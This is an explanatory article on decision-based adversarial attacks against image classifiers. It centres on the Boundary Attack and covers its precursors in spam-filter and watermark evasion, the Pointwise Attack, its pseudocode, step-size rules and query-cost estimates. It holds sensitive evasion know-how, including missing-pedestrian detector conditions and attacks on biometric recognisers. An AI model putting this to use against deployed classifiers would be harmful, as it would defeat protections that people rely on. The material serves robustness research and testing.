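# Random search for adversarial images using only a classifier's decision

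## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

An adversarial image is one that a classifier mislabels although people can easily see what it shows. The searches described here find such images by trial and error. They make small random changes to a picture, check the classifier's label after each one, and keep a change only if the label is still the one they need. The best-known is the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. In one example, they wanted a picture that people would see as a tiger cat but a neural network would label a Dalmatian. They started with a photograph of a Dalmatian, which the network labelled correctly, and moved it bit by bit toward a photograph of a cat, discarding any change that made the network stop labelling it a Dalmatian. After they had checked the label about 10,000 times, the picture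 was plainly a cat, with no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

The network serves as an *oracle*, which returns only a decision for each submitted image. A *query* is one submitted image and the decision returned for it, and researchers measure the effort of a search in queries. The cat photograph is the *target image*, the one the final image should resemble. The Dalmatian photograph is the *starting image*, and "Dalmatian" is the *required label*, the decision the network must return for every accepted image.

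The target image here is the cat and the target class is Dalmatian, so the search moves toward the cat while staying inside the target class. Many researchers call the cat the original image instead, because they think of the end product as a cat photograph with a small disturbance added. The word "adversarial" also has two meanings. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a person. Brendel and colleagues use the word for any image that meets the search's criterion, which includes the untouched Dalmatian photograph even though its label is correct.

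### Images as points in a space

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks that classify photographs, has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, typically between 0 and 255. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Every possible image of that size, including random static, is a point in the same space. A small change to an image is a short move from one point to another.

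The usual measure of such a move is the *L2 distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images at each coordinate. This is ordinary straight-line distance with more coordinates. It only roughly matches what people notice. Raising every value in the image by one step out of 255 moves it about 388, and hardly anyone would see the difference. Switching a single value from 0 to 255 moves it only 255 but may leave a visible dot. For comparison, an all-black image and an all-white one are about 98,900 apart.

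A classifier that gives every image one label divides this space by label. The *decision region* is the set of images that receive the required label, and the *decision boundary* is the surface where the label changes. The Dalmatian photograph lies inside the region and the cat photograph lies outside it. The best possible search result is the point in the region nearest to the cat, which lies on the boundary because the cat is outside the region.

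For neural networks, there is often a misclassified image very close to the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

There are two versions of the task. In the *targeted* setting the required label is one chosen class, as in the Dalmatian example. In the *untargeted* setting any label will do except the target image's own, so an image that people see as a cat may come out as a bus or a teapot. The untargeted region contains every targeted one, and its nearest point can never be farther away. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, cover both settings with one formula. With x for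 the target image and x′ for the image being sought, and with distance measured by L2, it reads:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x') = 1$$

The function Φ equals 1 when x′ has the required label and 0 when it does not. The pixel values of x′ must also stay within the valid range.

The searcher has both images and can compute the distance between them without querying the classifier. Only checking the condition Φ(x′) = 1 requires a query, so all the difficulty is in finding where the region lies.

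As Carlini and Wagner (2016) recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Szegedy and colleagues posed nearly the same problem in 2013, using squared distance, which gives the same solution. They found the label condition too hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty that grows as the network's output moves away from the wanted label, and minimised the distance and the penalty together. This works well for someone who can look inside the network and work out the penalty's slope. Someone who receives only labels cannot compute the penalty, so they still have to deal with the label condition directly.

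### What the searcher can see

The difficulty of the task depends on what the searcher can learn about the classifier. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three levels of access. With *white-box* access, the searcher knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute a gradient. The gradient gives how much a slight increase in each of the image's 150,528 values would raise or lower the network's confidence in a label, so a single calculation provides a useful direction for changing the image. With *black-box* access, the searcher can only submit images and see the output. *Grey-box* access falls in between, for instance when the searcher knows the architecture but not the parameters.

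Black-box outputs are not all alike, though. A *score-based* attack receives numbers, such as a probability for each of a thousand classes. A *decision-based* or *hard-label* attack receives the final label and nothing more. (A further approach, the transfer attack, sidesteps the problem: the attacker trains a substitute network, finds adversarial images for it, and hopes that they fool the real one too.)

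Scores help so much because they respond to small changes. If a nudge toward the cat lowers the probability of "Dalmatian" from 0.97 to 0.96, the searcher learns that the nudge mattered, and after enough nudges can estimate the gradient without seeing inside the network. With labels alone, every small change well inside the Dalmatian region returns "Dalmatian", which is why hard-label methods have to work in a narrow zone around the boundary, as Xu and colleagues point out. Even there, each answer in the targeted setting is effectively a yes or no, which gives one bit of information about an image with 150,528 coordinates.

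Hard-label attacks need a large number of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) puts the number at up to tens of thousands, most of them very similar to one another. Defence researchers sometimes set hard-label attacks aside for this reason. For example, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) concentrates on score-based attacks on the grounds that they are generally stronger and harder to defend against.

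The weaker attacker is still worth studying because cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often reveal only the top label, so hard-label access may be all that an outsider gets. Brendel and colleagues also argue that a defence can hide or flatten a network's gradients without moving its decision boundary, which makes the network look robust in gradient-based tests. A search that uses only decisions does not depend on gradients, so it has a better chance of showing that the network is still vulnerable.

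### Searching by query before 2017

Before researchers became interested in adversarial images, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked in *Adversarial Learning* what a spammer could achieve using only a filter's yes-or-no answers. The spammer has an ideal sales message, which the filter blocks, and one legitimate message, which it lets through. The spammer sends test messages to find one that gets through and differs as little as possible from the ideal one. The formula above describes the same problem, with pixel values in place of words.

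Lowd and Meek worked with linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold, so the decision boundary is flat. For continuous features, their algorithm measured the weights one after another and then calculated the smallest change needed to evade the classifier. For features that are simply present or absent, such as words, their method was much closer to the later image searches. It starts from the legitimate message and tries removing one of its differences from the ideal message, or replacing two differences with a single new one. It keeps a change only if the filter still lets the message through, and stops when no such change remains. Lowd and Meek proved that, if all word changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of differences from the ideal message.

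They tried a faster version on two filters built from 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. With 23,000 English words to choose from, the median run used 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. Restricting the choice to the 1,000 most common words reduced the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half the runs ended within 17 percent of the lowest possible cost, and the worst ended 50 percent above it. These figures somewhat overstate the search's performance because they exclude runs that never found a feature whose change flipped the decision. Such runs made up about 16 percent of the total for one filter and 28 percent for the other.

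In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010, journal version 2012), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the problem to curved boundaries. They required only that one of the classifier's two regions be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. They also showed that the searcher doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary, which Lowd and Meek had done for continuous features. In the simplest case, their method sends probes in many directions, all at the same distance from the ideal instance. If every probe is blocked, convexity guarantees that everything between them is blocked too. For some distance measures, this takes a manageable number of queries. However, the guarantee depends on convexity, and Brendel and colleagues set this line of work aside as inapplicable to other kinds of model, including deep networks.

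Watermarking researchers had been working separately on the same problem. A watermark detector reports whether an image carries a hidden ownership mark. In an oracle attack, someone alters a marked image until the detector no longer finds the mark, while trying to degrade the image as little as possible. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) wrote this task and the evasion of a classifier as the same constrained minimisation. They observed that the two fields had developed similar attacks and defences in parallel without noticing.

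For neural networks and images, the nearest precursor is probably *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016). Its first experiment needed only labels. It strongly changed one randomly chosen pixel and checked whether the network still classified the image correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the largest change tried caused an error at almost 80 percent of the randomly chosen pixels on average, but changes of that size could push a pixel's value outside the valid range and leave an invalid image. The paper's second method fixed this with a greedy search. Each round tests a set of pixels, ranks them by how much changing each one lowers the probability of the correct label, changes the best few, and looks for the next candidates nearby. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method altered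 about 0.5 percent of the pixels in an image. It is a score-based method because it needs the probability of the correct label.

Both of their methods start from a correctly labelled image and alter it until the label changes. This works poorly for a gradual search that sees only labels. The classifier still returns "tiger cat" after almost every small change to the cat photograph, so the searcher can't tell a promising change from a useless one.

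Brendel and colleagues adapted random search, which *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019) traces to Rastrigin in 1963. The method draws a random change, applies it only if it improves the objective (*greedy acceptance*), and repeats. Rastrigin drew changes of a fixed length in uniformly random directions. Later variants differ mainly in the distribution from which they draw changes, called the *proposal distribution*. Random search needs no gradient, but it does need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement.

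The reversal of 2017 supplied a measure of progress. The search starts far from the target image, at an image that already has the label the attacker wants, and a candidate is better if it is closer to the target image. The searcher can measure that distance without querying the oracle. The Boundary Attack also builds a step toward the target image into every proposed move, so it only has to test the label. Its *acceptance rate* is the share of proposed moves that pass this test.

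Brendel and colleagues say their procedure, the Boundary Attack, reverses the logic of essentially all earlier attacks. That seems fair for attacks on images, but Lowd and Meek's search through email had worked in the same direction twelve years earlier, though it tried changes in order rather than drawing them at random. Because of this earlier work, NIST goes too far in calling the Boundary Attack the first decision-based method. Brendel and colleagues make a narrower claim that holds up better, that it was the first effective decision-based attack on deep networks and natural photographs.

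## How the search works, step by step

The simplest search of this kind picks a few pixels of the current image at random, moves their values slightly toward those of the target image, and keeps the change if the classifier still returns the required label. Each change it keeps brings the image closer to the target.

### Resetting one pixel at a time

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) published a closely related search, the Pointwise Attack, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. The attack takes a digit that the classifier classifies correctly, the target image, and adds salt-and-pepper noise, turning random pixels fully black or fully white, until the classifier misclassifies it. The result is the starting image. The attack then goes through the changed pixels one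 at a time, resetting each to its original value and querying the classifier. If the image is still misclassified, the pixel stays reset. Otherwise, the attack restores the noise. It repeats these passes because a pixel that could not be reset earlier may become resettable after others change, and it stops when no more pixels can be reset.

Like the Pointwise Attack, Lowd and Meek's email search removed differences one by one. It also had a second move that replaced two differences with a new one, which the Pointwise Attack does not do.

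The attack tries to minimise the number of pixels changed, called the L0 distance, regardless of how much each pixel changes. On an ordinary network, salt-and-pepper noise alone had to change a median of 44 of the 784 pixels to cause an error, and the Pointwise Attack reduced this to 9. On a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist adversarial images, the median fell from 13.5 pixels to 4. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019), which used the Pointwise Attack to test a defence with no usable gradient, notes that the figure of 9 is comparable to the mean of 8.5 pixels reported for a gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner. Comparing a median with a mean is rough, but it suggests that plain greedy resetting does well by this measure.

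The Pointwise Attack does less well by L2 distance. Schott and colleagues ran it and the Boundary Attack on six classifiers and measured the median L2 distance between the original and adversarial images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A smaller distance means a more successful attack.

| Classifier | Boundary Attack | Pointwise Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Madry and colleagues' network | 1.4 | 1.9 |
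| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Schott and colleagues' own model | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary network, binarised input | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Schott and colleagues' own model, binarised input | 6.0 | 3.1 |

The Boundary Attack came closer on the four classifiers that use the full range of grey values, and the Pointwise Attack came closer on the two that first *binarise* the picture, setting each pixel to pure black or pure white depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. This is probably because binarising removes any change that doesn't carry a pixel across 0.5, so a small random change spread over the whole picture mostly has no effect, while completely resetting one pixel often does.

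Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, the documentation for a software package by Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, describes a finer version of the Pointwise Attack. For each pixel, it runs a binary search between the noisy value and the original to find how far the pixel can move back before the label changes, which takes several queries. Even with one query per coordinate, a single pass over a colour photograph of the size described earlier would take 150,528 queries if every value differed from the original.

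### A dead end in two pixels

The weakness of moving pixels only toward the target shows up in an image with just two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Let the target image be (0, 0), with both values measured as differences from the target, so that they may be negative. Let the classifier return the required label as long as

$$x_1 + 3x_2 \ge 3$$

The decision boundary is then a straight line through (3, 0) and (0, 1). The point on that line nearest to the target is (0.3, 0.9), about 0.95 away.

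Suppose the search starts at (5, 2) and happens to change the second pixel first. It can reduce x₂ to 0, because 5 + 0 is still at least 3. It then reduces x₁ from 5 to 3 and stops, because reducing x₁ further would change the label and x₂ already matches the target. The final image, (3, 0), is at a distance of 3 from the target, more than three times as far as the best image.

If the search had started with the first pixel, it would have brought x₁ to 0 and then x₂ to 1, ending at a distance of 1. If it alternated between small changes to each pixel, it could end at any point on the line between those two endpoints. It gets stuck at every such point because lowering either value crosses the boundary. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the order of the moves, which may be why Schott and colleagues' L0 results come from a version of the attack marked "10x", apparently meaning ten runs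 per image.

Although (3, 0) is a poor result in L2 distance, it is optimal by the measure that the Pointwise Attack minimises, which is the number of pixels that differ from the target. Only one pixel differs, and no image in the region has fewer differences.

To get out of (3, 0), the search has to move one pixel away from its target value. Suppose it turns the line from the target to the current image by 0.1 radian, about 6 degrees, while keeping its length at 3. The image moves to about (2.99, 0.30), which puts the second pixel farther from its target value. But x₁ + 3x₂ is now 3.88, which is above 3, so the label stays the same. The search can then move straight toward the target until the sum falls back to 3, at a distance of 2.32.

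Repeating the two moves brings the distance to 1.90 after two turns, 1.44 after four, 1.05 after eight and 0.95 after twelve. Turning the other way at the start would have led to (2.99, −0.30), where the sum is 2.09 and the label is lost. The search can find out which way to turn only by trying a direction and querying the classifier.

The Boundary Attack consists of two moves. The *sideways step*, which Brendel and colleagues call the orthogonal step, turns around the target image while keeping the same distance from it, and the *inward step* moves toward the target. In two dimensions, the sideways step can go only two ways. For a colour photograph with 150,528 coordinates, the images at a given distance from the target form a spherical surface with 150,527 dimensions, and the search picks a random direction along it.

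### Choosing the starting image

In the untargeted setting, Brendel and colleagues make a starting image of static by drawing every pixel value at random between 0 and 255. If the classifier gives the static the same label as the target image, they discard it and draw again. In the targeted setting, they start from any image that the classifier puts in the chosen class, such as the photograph of the Dalmatian, because random static would hardly ever receive one particular label out of a thousand.

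Static is far from any photograph, so later implementations often start closer. By default, Foolbox's original version blends the target image with static, testing different proportions until the label changes. This puts the starting image near the decision boundary but uses some queries. In *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021) try adding different samples of Gaussian noise to the target image until one causes an error. After 100 failures, they use an ordinary image from the test set instead.

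### One move in full

Let x be the target image, x′ the current image, and d the L2 distance between them. Two numbers control the size of each move. The first, δ (delta), is the length of the random change η relative to d. The second, ε (epsilon), is the share of the distance that the move removes:

$$\|\eta\|_2 = \delta \, d \qquad\qquad d - d_{\text{new}} = \epsilon \, d$$

Both sizes are relative, so the moves shrink automatically as the search gets closer. (The pseudocode that Brendel and colleagues print defines distance as the square of the L2 distance. The nearest image is the same either way, but the step formulas only work with the plain distance.)

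Ideally, Brendel and colleagues would draw each move from the most random distribution that satisfies these two conditions and keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. Sampling from that distribution is difficult, so they approximate it in several stages.

The search draws one number for each coordinate, independently, from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Together, these numbers form a direction in image space, and every direction is equally likely. Later researchers replaced the Gaussian with distributions that suit photographs better.

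**Rescaling and clipping.** The search multiplies all the numbers by the same factor so that the whole change has length δd, then adds the change to the current image. It then sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 255 to 255.

**Projection onto the sphere.** The random change usually alters the image's distance to the target slightly. The search corrects this by moving the image straight toward or away from the target until it is again at distance d. The result is the sideways candidate.

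Fu and colleagues wrote out the arithmetic of this stage while building a program that searches automatically for new attacks. In their version, the search first removes from η the part that points toward or away from the target, and then restores the length δd. What remains is at a right angle to the line between the two images. By Pythagoras, adding it raises the distance from d to d√(1 + δ²), so dividing by that root brings the image back to the sphere:

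$$x_{\text{side}} = x + \frac{(x' - x) + \eta}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}}$$

For photographs, removing that part first hardly matters, because a random direction in 150,528 coordinates typically has only about 1/388 of its length along any given line. The formula also connects δ with the two-pixel example, because it turns the line from the target to the image by an angle whose tangent is δ. A turn of 0.1 radian therefore corresponds to a δ of almost exactly 0.1.

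In the first label test, the search submits the sideways candidate to the classifier. If the label has changed, the search discards the candidate and draws another from the old position.

**The inward step.** If the label has held, the search moves the candidate straight toward the target by a distance of εd:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (1 - \epsilon)\,(x_{\text{side}} - x)$$

**The second label test.** The search submits the new image to the classifier too. If the image still has the required label, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the search keeps the current image. The basic algorithm treats the sideways and inward steps as one proposal, so it keeps both or neither. Fu and colleagues' general template for such attacks has the same effect, because it accepts an image only if it has the required label and is closer to the target than the best one so far.

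Suppose the Dalmatian and the cat are 30,000 apart, a typical difference of about 77 brightness levels at each coordinate. With δ and ε both at 0.01, the sideways step has a length of 300, or about 0.8 of a level per coordinate. This step alone would raise the distance to 30,001.5, but the projection removes the extra 1.5. The inward step then reduces the distance to 29,700. At this rate, 69 successful moves halve the distance. When the images are 300 apart, the same δ gives a sideways step of length 3, less than a hundredth of a level per coordinate. Steps this small require fractional pixel values, and Foolbox's original version did its internal calculations in double precision for numerical stability.

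Clipping complicates the geometry slightly. The target image is itself within the valid range, so cutting a pixel value back to the limit can only bring it closer to the target's value. After clipping, the sideways candidate may therefore lie a little inside the sphere. Fu and colleagues' version compensates by shortening the inward step, so that the whole move still removes exactly the share ε of the distance. ARES, a library of attacks from Tsinghua University, makes the same correction. (Readers of its code should beware of the names, since the variable for the inward step there is `orthogonal_step`.)

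Brendel and colleagues say that the whole move stays close to δd in length when both step sizes are small, but this also requires ε to be much smaller than δ. The two steps are at right angles, so when they are equal the whole move is about 41 percent longer than either.

### Adjusting the step sizes

Both step sizes have to shrink during the run for the search to keep moving. In the two-pixel example, the search could cut its distance by 23 percent after the first turn of 0.1 radian, so any ε up to about 0.227 would have passed the second test. After the twelfth turn, it could cut the distance by only 1 percent. A thirteenth turn of the same size would fail because it overshoots the nearest point, and the sum x₁ + 3x₂ drops to 2.9997. A turn half as large would still work, but it would gain only about 0.1 percent.

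The Boundary Attack adjusts δ according to how often the sideways candidates keep their label. Brendel and colleagues took the idea from trust-region methods, which approximate a complicated function with a simple one and adjust their step size according to how well the approximation holds. The Boundary Attack approximates the boundary near the current image as flat. If the image lies on a flat boundary, each sideways direction that leads into the region has an opposite that leads out of it, so about half of all random sideways steps should keep the label. A share much lower than 50 percent suggests that the steps are too long for the approximation to hold, so the search reduces δ. When the share is close to 50 percent or higher, it increases δ.

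A share near 100 percent usually means that the image is still deep inside the region, as it is when a targeted search starts from a clear photograph of a Dalmatian. The step sizes then grow, and the search soon reaches the boundary.

The argument for 50 percent holds only for short steps, because the sideways step follows a sphere that curves toward the target. Somewhat more than half of the longer steps therefore fail even when the boundary is perfectly flat. At the point on a flat boundary nearest the target, every sideways step fails. In the two-pixel example, even a tiny turn in either direction from (0.3, 0.9) loses the label. The share of successful sideways steps can thus fall because the boundary is curved or because the search has nearly finished, and the rule reduces δ in both cases.

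The rule for ε is similar but uses the second test. The search reduces ε if too few inward steps succeed and increases it if too many do. Brendel and colleagues don't give figures for "too few" or "too many". They say that the largest workable inward step depends on the angle of the boundary near the current image, and that ε typically has to shrink as the search approaches the target.

The current version of Foolbox starts both step sizes at 0.01 and adjusts them by multiplying or dividing by 1.5. The ARES code has thresholds of 50 percent for enlarging the steps and 20 percent for reducing them, but it never records the successes and failures that would trigger the rule.

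Fu and colleagues report that keeping δ fixed throughout the run has a negligible effect on performance if its initial value is suitable, and that only ε then needs adjusting. For their own attacks, they used a single step size and aimed for a success rate of 25 percent. They cite the Evolutionary Attack of 2019, a later search of the same family, as aiming for 20 percent. That attack multiplies its step size by e raised to the power p − 0.2 after every 30 attempts, where p is the share of those attempts that succeeded. The step shrinks by 18 percent if none succeeded and slightly more than doubles if all did.

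These figures are lower than 50 percent because they refer to the complete move, whereas the 50 percent rule applies to the sideways step alone. A complete move succeeds less often because the inward step must succeed too.

Testing the sideways step separately also uses extra queries. If half of the sideways candidates keep their label, each proposal takes one and a half queries on average, since every success leads to a second test. ARES submits only the final image, which takes one query per proposal, but a rejection then doesn't show whether the sideways step or the inward step was too long. A compromise is to run the separate test only occasionally, and Foolbox's current version has a setting for how often it updates its statistics, which defaults to every ten steps.

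### When the search stops

Brendel and colleagues consider the search converged when ε approaches zero. At that point even a tiny inward step nearly always loses the label, so the search can't progress further from its current position. Foolbox sets the threshold at 0.0000001. If ε starts at 0.01 and is divided by 1.5 each time, it falls below the threshold after 29 reductions, assuming it never increases along the way.

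Many runs end sooner because they reach a length limit. Foolbox's current version allows 25,000 steps by default. The original allowed 5,000 iterations with up to 25 random directions in each, for a maximum of 125,000 attempts. It also ran a check before declaring convergence that the current version omits. Two studies that report results for "the Boundary Attack" may therefore have stopped it at quite different points.

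Convergence in this sense doesn't guarantee that the search has found the nearest image in the region, since ε can also shrink when the search is stuck at a more distant one.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
x = target image
current = starting image, which has the required label
delta = epsilon = 0.01

repeat until epsilon is nearly 0 or the queries run out:
    d = L2 distance between x and current
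    noise = one Gaussian number per coordinate, rescaled to length delta * d
    sideways = current + noise, clipped, then put back at distance d from x
    if sideways has the required label:                  (first query)
        inward = sideways, moved toward x by epsilon * d
        if inward has the required label:                (second query)
            current = inward
    from time to time:
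        adjust delta by the recent success rate of the first query
        adjust epsilon by the recent success rate of the second query

return current
```

### Other conditions than a single label

The search needs only a yes or no for each image, so the condition can be any rule that turns the oracle's output into a yes or no. The rule need not be about one label, and it need not be smooth or have a gradient.

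Brendel and colleagues suggest several conditions. One is that the correct label must be missing from the classifier's top few guesses, which is harder to achieve than an ordinary misclassification. Another is that a confidence score must pass some threshold. The search then uses only whether the score passed, not the score itself. For a speech recogniser, the search would alter a sound recording instead of an image, and the condition could be based on the share of words the recogniser gets wrong. *Criterial for Object Detection Models*, part of the documentation for the robustness-testing package Perceptron, defines a condition for systems that locate and name several objects in a picture. An image meets this condition if a chosen class, such as "pedestrian", does not appear among the detected objects.

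The search requires only a starting image that meets the condition. Brendel and colleagues say finding one is trivial in most cases. In the missing pedestrian example, a blank picture would normally work. A condition that requires one particular output is harder to meet, because the searcher must already have an image that produces it, such as the photograph of the Dalmatian.

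## What theory says about the number of queries

The number of queries a search needs depends mainly on how many coordinates the image has. A colour photograph has so many that a random change hardly ever points in a useful direction, so even the accepted moves gain little. Plane geometry gives an estimate of this gain, assuming that the boundary is flat, pixel values have no limits, and the search always uses the best step size. Because these assumptions are idealised, the results are rough figures rather than theorems about the Boundary Attack.

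Let n be the number of coordinates, which is 150,528 for the photographs described earlier. As before, d is the L2 distance between the current image and the target image.

### Blind steps away from the boundary

Suppose the current image is so deep inside the decision region that every nearby image also has the required label. A blind search adds Gaussian noise to the image, submits the result, and keeps it if it is closer to the target image.

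Suppose the two images are 30,000 apart and the noise has length 95. Typically about 1/388 of that length, or 0.24, lies along the line to the target, and this part is as likely to point away from the target as toward it. The rest is at a right angle to the line and, by Pythagoras, adds 95² / (2 × 30,000), or 0.15, to the distance. The image gets closer only when the noise moves it more than 0.15 toward the target, which happens in 27 percent of attempts. Averaged over all attempts, including the failed ones, the distance falls by 0.04.

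For the general case, let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation σd/n, and let Z be a standard Gaussian number that stands for the part of the noise along the line. The move then shortens the distance by a share of about (σZ − σ²/2)/n. The search keeps the move only when this share is positive, so the average gain per query is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma f\left(\frac{\sigma}{2}\right)-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,F\left(-\frac{\sigma}{2}\right)\right]$$

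Here f is the height of the standard normal curve, and F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The gain peaks at 0.2025/n, when σ is 1.224. Shorter steps succeed more often, up to half the time, but each success gains less, while longer steps mostly go sideways.

At the peak rate, cutting the distance tenfold takes 11.4n queries (n × ln 10 / 0.2025), or 1.7 million for a photograph. A binary search along the straight line between the two images needs about ten queries, because halving the interval ten times locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance.

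The searcher can measure distance without the oracle, so the blind search need not submit the 73 percent of candidates that are farther away. Leaving them out reduces the number of queries from 1.7 million to about 460,000. The Boundary Attack's inward step saves far more. With ε at 0.01, 230 successful moves cut the distance tenfold in 460 queries, or fewer if ε grows along the way. Most of the queries are needed after the image reaches the boundary, where it can no longer move straight toward the target without losing the label.

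### Sideways steps along a flat boundary

At the boundary, progress depends on the *boundary angle* θ, the angle between the line from the target image to the current image and the perpendicular to the boundary. In the two-pixel example, θ is about 72 degrees at the dead end (3, 0) and zero at the nearest point, (0.3, 0.9). On a flat boundary, the distance d equals the shortest possible distance divided by cos θ, so the search can get closer only by reducing θ. Only one of the sideways directions leads straight toward the nearest point.

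A sideways step of relative size δ affects the label in two ways. The part of the step along the useful direction is typically δd/√n long, and it carries the image into or out of the region by sin θ times that length. Meanwhile, the sphere curves toward the target, which brings the image closer to losing its label by about cos θ times δ²d/2. The label survives if the first effect is favourable and outweighs the second. The probability of this is about

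$$F\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2\tan\theta}\right)$$

After a successful sideways step, the search moves inward until it meets the boundary again. Assume for the moment that it knows how far to go and spends no queries finding out. The distance then shrinks by a share of δ tan θ Z/√n − δ²/2, which has the same form as the expression for blind steps. The best average gain per query is therefore

$$\frac{0.2025\,\tan^2\theta}{n}$$

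The search achieves this when δ is 1.224 tan θ/√n, and 27 percent of its sideways steps then keep the label.

The gain approaches zero as the image approaches the nearest point, because tan θ does. The excess distance, or how much farther the image is than the nearest possible one, also shrinks in proportion to θ², so each query removes a constant share of it, about 0.405/n. The excess falls tenfold every 5.7n queries, or about 860,000 queries for a photograph.

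Adding up the gains over a whole run gives the rule that each query reduces sin θ by a fraction of 0.2025/n. If the nearest image with the required label is 300 from the target and the search starts at a boundary point 30,000 away, the model predicts the following.

| Distance reached | Boundary angle | Queries so far | Best δ | Sideways steps that keep the label if δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
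| 30,000 | 89° | 0 | 0.32 | 49% |
| 3,000 | 84° | 3,700 | 0.031 | 42% |
| 600 | 60° | 107,000 | 0.0055 | 13% |
| 330 | 25° | 650,000 | 0.0014 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 303 | 8° | 1.46 million | 0.00045 | practically none |

The search covers 98 percent of the starting distance in the first 107,000 queries, but reducing the distance from 330 to 303 takes about 800,000. Accepting an image 10 percent farther away than the best one, rather than 1 percent, cuts the number of queries by more than half. Brendel and colleagues measured an average of 1.2 million queries on one network. This is the same order of magnitude as the model's prediction, but the agreement may be partly luck because the model simplifies so much.

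As the last column shows, a δ that works well at a distance of 3,000 is useless at 330.

In this model, the best acceptance rate for a search to aim for is 27 percent, well below the 50 percent that Brendel and colleagues use to judge whether the boundary is approximately flat. If the search kept its sideways steps short enough for 45 percent to succeed, it would progress at only 42 percent of the best speed, and its speed would fall to zero as the rate approached 50 percent. Aiming somewhat too low slows the search only a little. At 20 percent it would still reach 93 percent of the best speed, and at 10 percent it would reach 60 percent. The efficiency of the Boundary Attack's own rule depends on how far the acceptance rate must fall before δ shrinks, which Brendel and colleagues don't specify.

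### Drawing moves from fewer directions

The factor n appears in these formulas because the noise spreads evenly over all n coordinates, and only one direction is useful. A search can use fewer queries if it has a rough estimate of that direction.

Suppose it draws its sideways steps from only k dimensions, for example by generating noise on a coarse grid and enlarging it to the full image. Let s be the share of the useful direction that those k dimensions contain, measured by squared length. A random step then has a typical component of √(s/k) times its length along the useful direction, instead of √(1/n). The gain depends on the square of this component, so it changes by a factor of

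$$\frac{s\,n}{k}$$

A grid of 28 × 28 points with three colours has 2,352 dimensions, a sixty-fourth of the original number. If it contains half of the useful direction, the gain per query rises 32-fold, and cutting the excess tenfold takes about 27,000 queries instead of 860,000. If it contains less than 1/64 of that direction, or 1.6 percent, the search is slower than without the grid.

Reducing the number of dimensions doesn't help by itself. On average, k dimensions picked at random contain a share of about k/n, so the factor is 1. The benefit comes entirely from knowing something about the classifier, such as that its boundary is more sensitive to broad patterns than to fine grain.

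Staying in the same k dimensions for the whole run also limits the final result, because the search can use only the part of the useful direction that lies in those dimensions. If it starts far away on a flat boundary, the closest image it can reach is 1/√s times as far from the target as the nearest image on the boundary. When s is one half, that is 41 percent farther. A search could avoid this limit by starting with a coarse grid and switching to finer ones later.

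### Costs that the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is probably the queries needed for the inward step. It assumes that the search moves exactly to the boundary without using any, but the Boundary Attack chooses ε in advance and then tests whether the label stays the same. If it submits only the final image, and δ and ε both have their best values, the average gain falls from 0.2025 to 0.083 tan²θ/n, and only 12 percent of moves succeed. Cutting the excess tenfold then takes 13.9n queries, or 2.1 million. Submitting the sideways candidate as well, as the original version does, raises this to about 2.6 million. Finding the boundary by a ten-query binary search after every successful sideways step would take about 3.2 million.

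The search also has to tune its step sizes from limited evidence. If the true acceptance rate is 27 percent, the share observed in 30 attempts will typically be off by about 8 percentage points. The speed changes little between acceptance rates of 20 and 35 percent, so an error of this size does not usually slow the search much.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so clipping removes about half of the random changes where the photograph is pure black or pure white. The nearest point on a flat boundary may also require values outside this range, in which case the nearest valid image on the boundary is farther away than the model predicts.

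Real boundaries are curved, too. If the curvature is gentle and equal in every direction, the 5.7n figure still roughly holds. Uneven curvature slows the search, because a step short enough for the most sharply curved directions makes little progress in the others. Research on a closely related family of algorithms describes this slowdown more exactly.

### What researchers have proved about evolution strategies

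Ingo Rechenberg developed the *(1+1) evolution strategy* in the early 1970s to minimise functions that can be evaluated but not differentiated. It keeps one current point and creates each candidate by adding Gaussian noise to that point. The candidate replaces the current point if its value is no worse. The usual version multiplies the step size by a constant α after a success and divides it by the fourth root of α after a failure. These adjustments cancel out when one attempt in five succeeds, which is why this is called the "one-fifth success rule".

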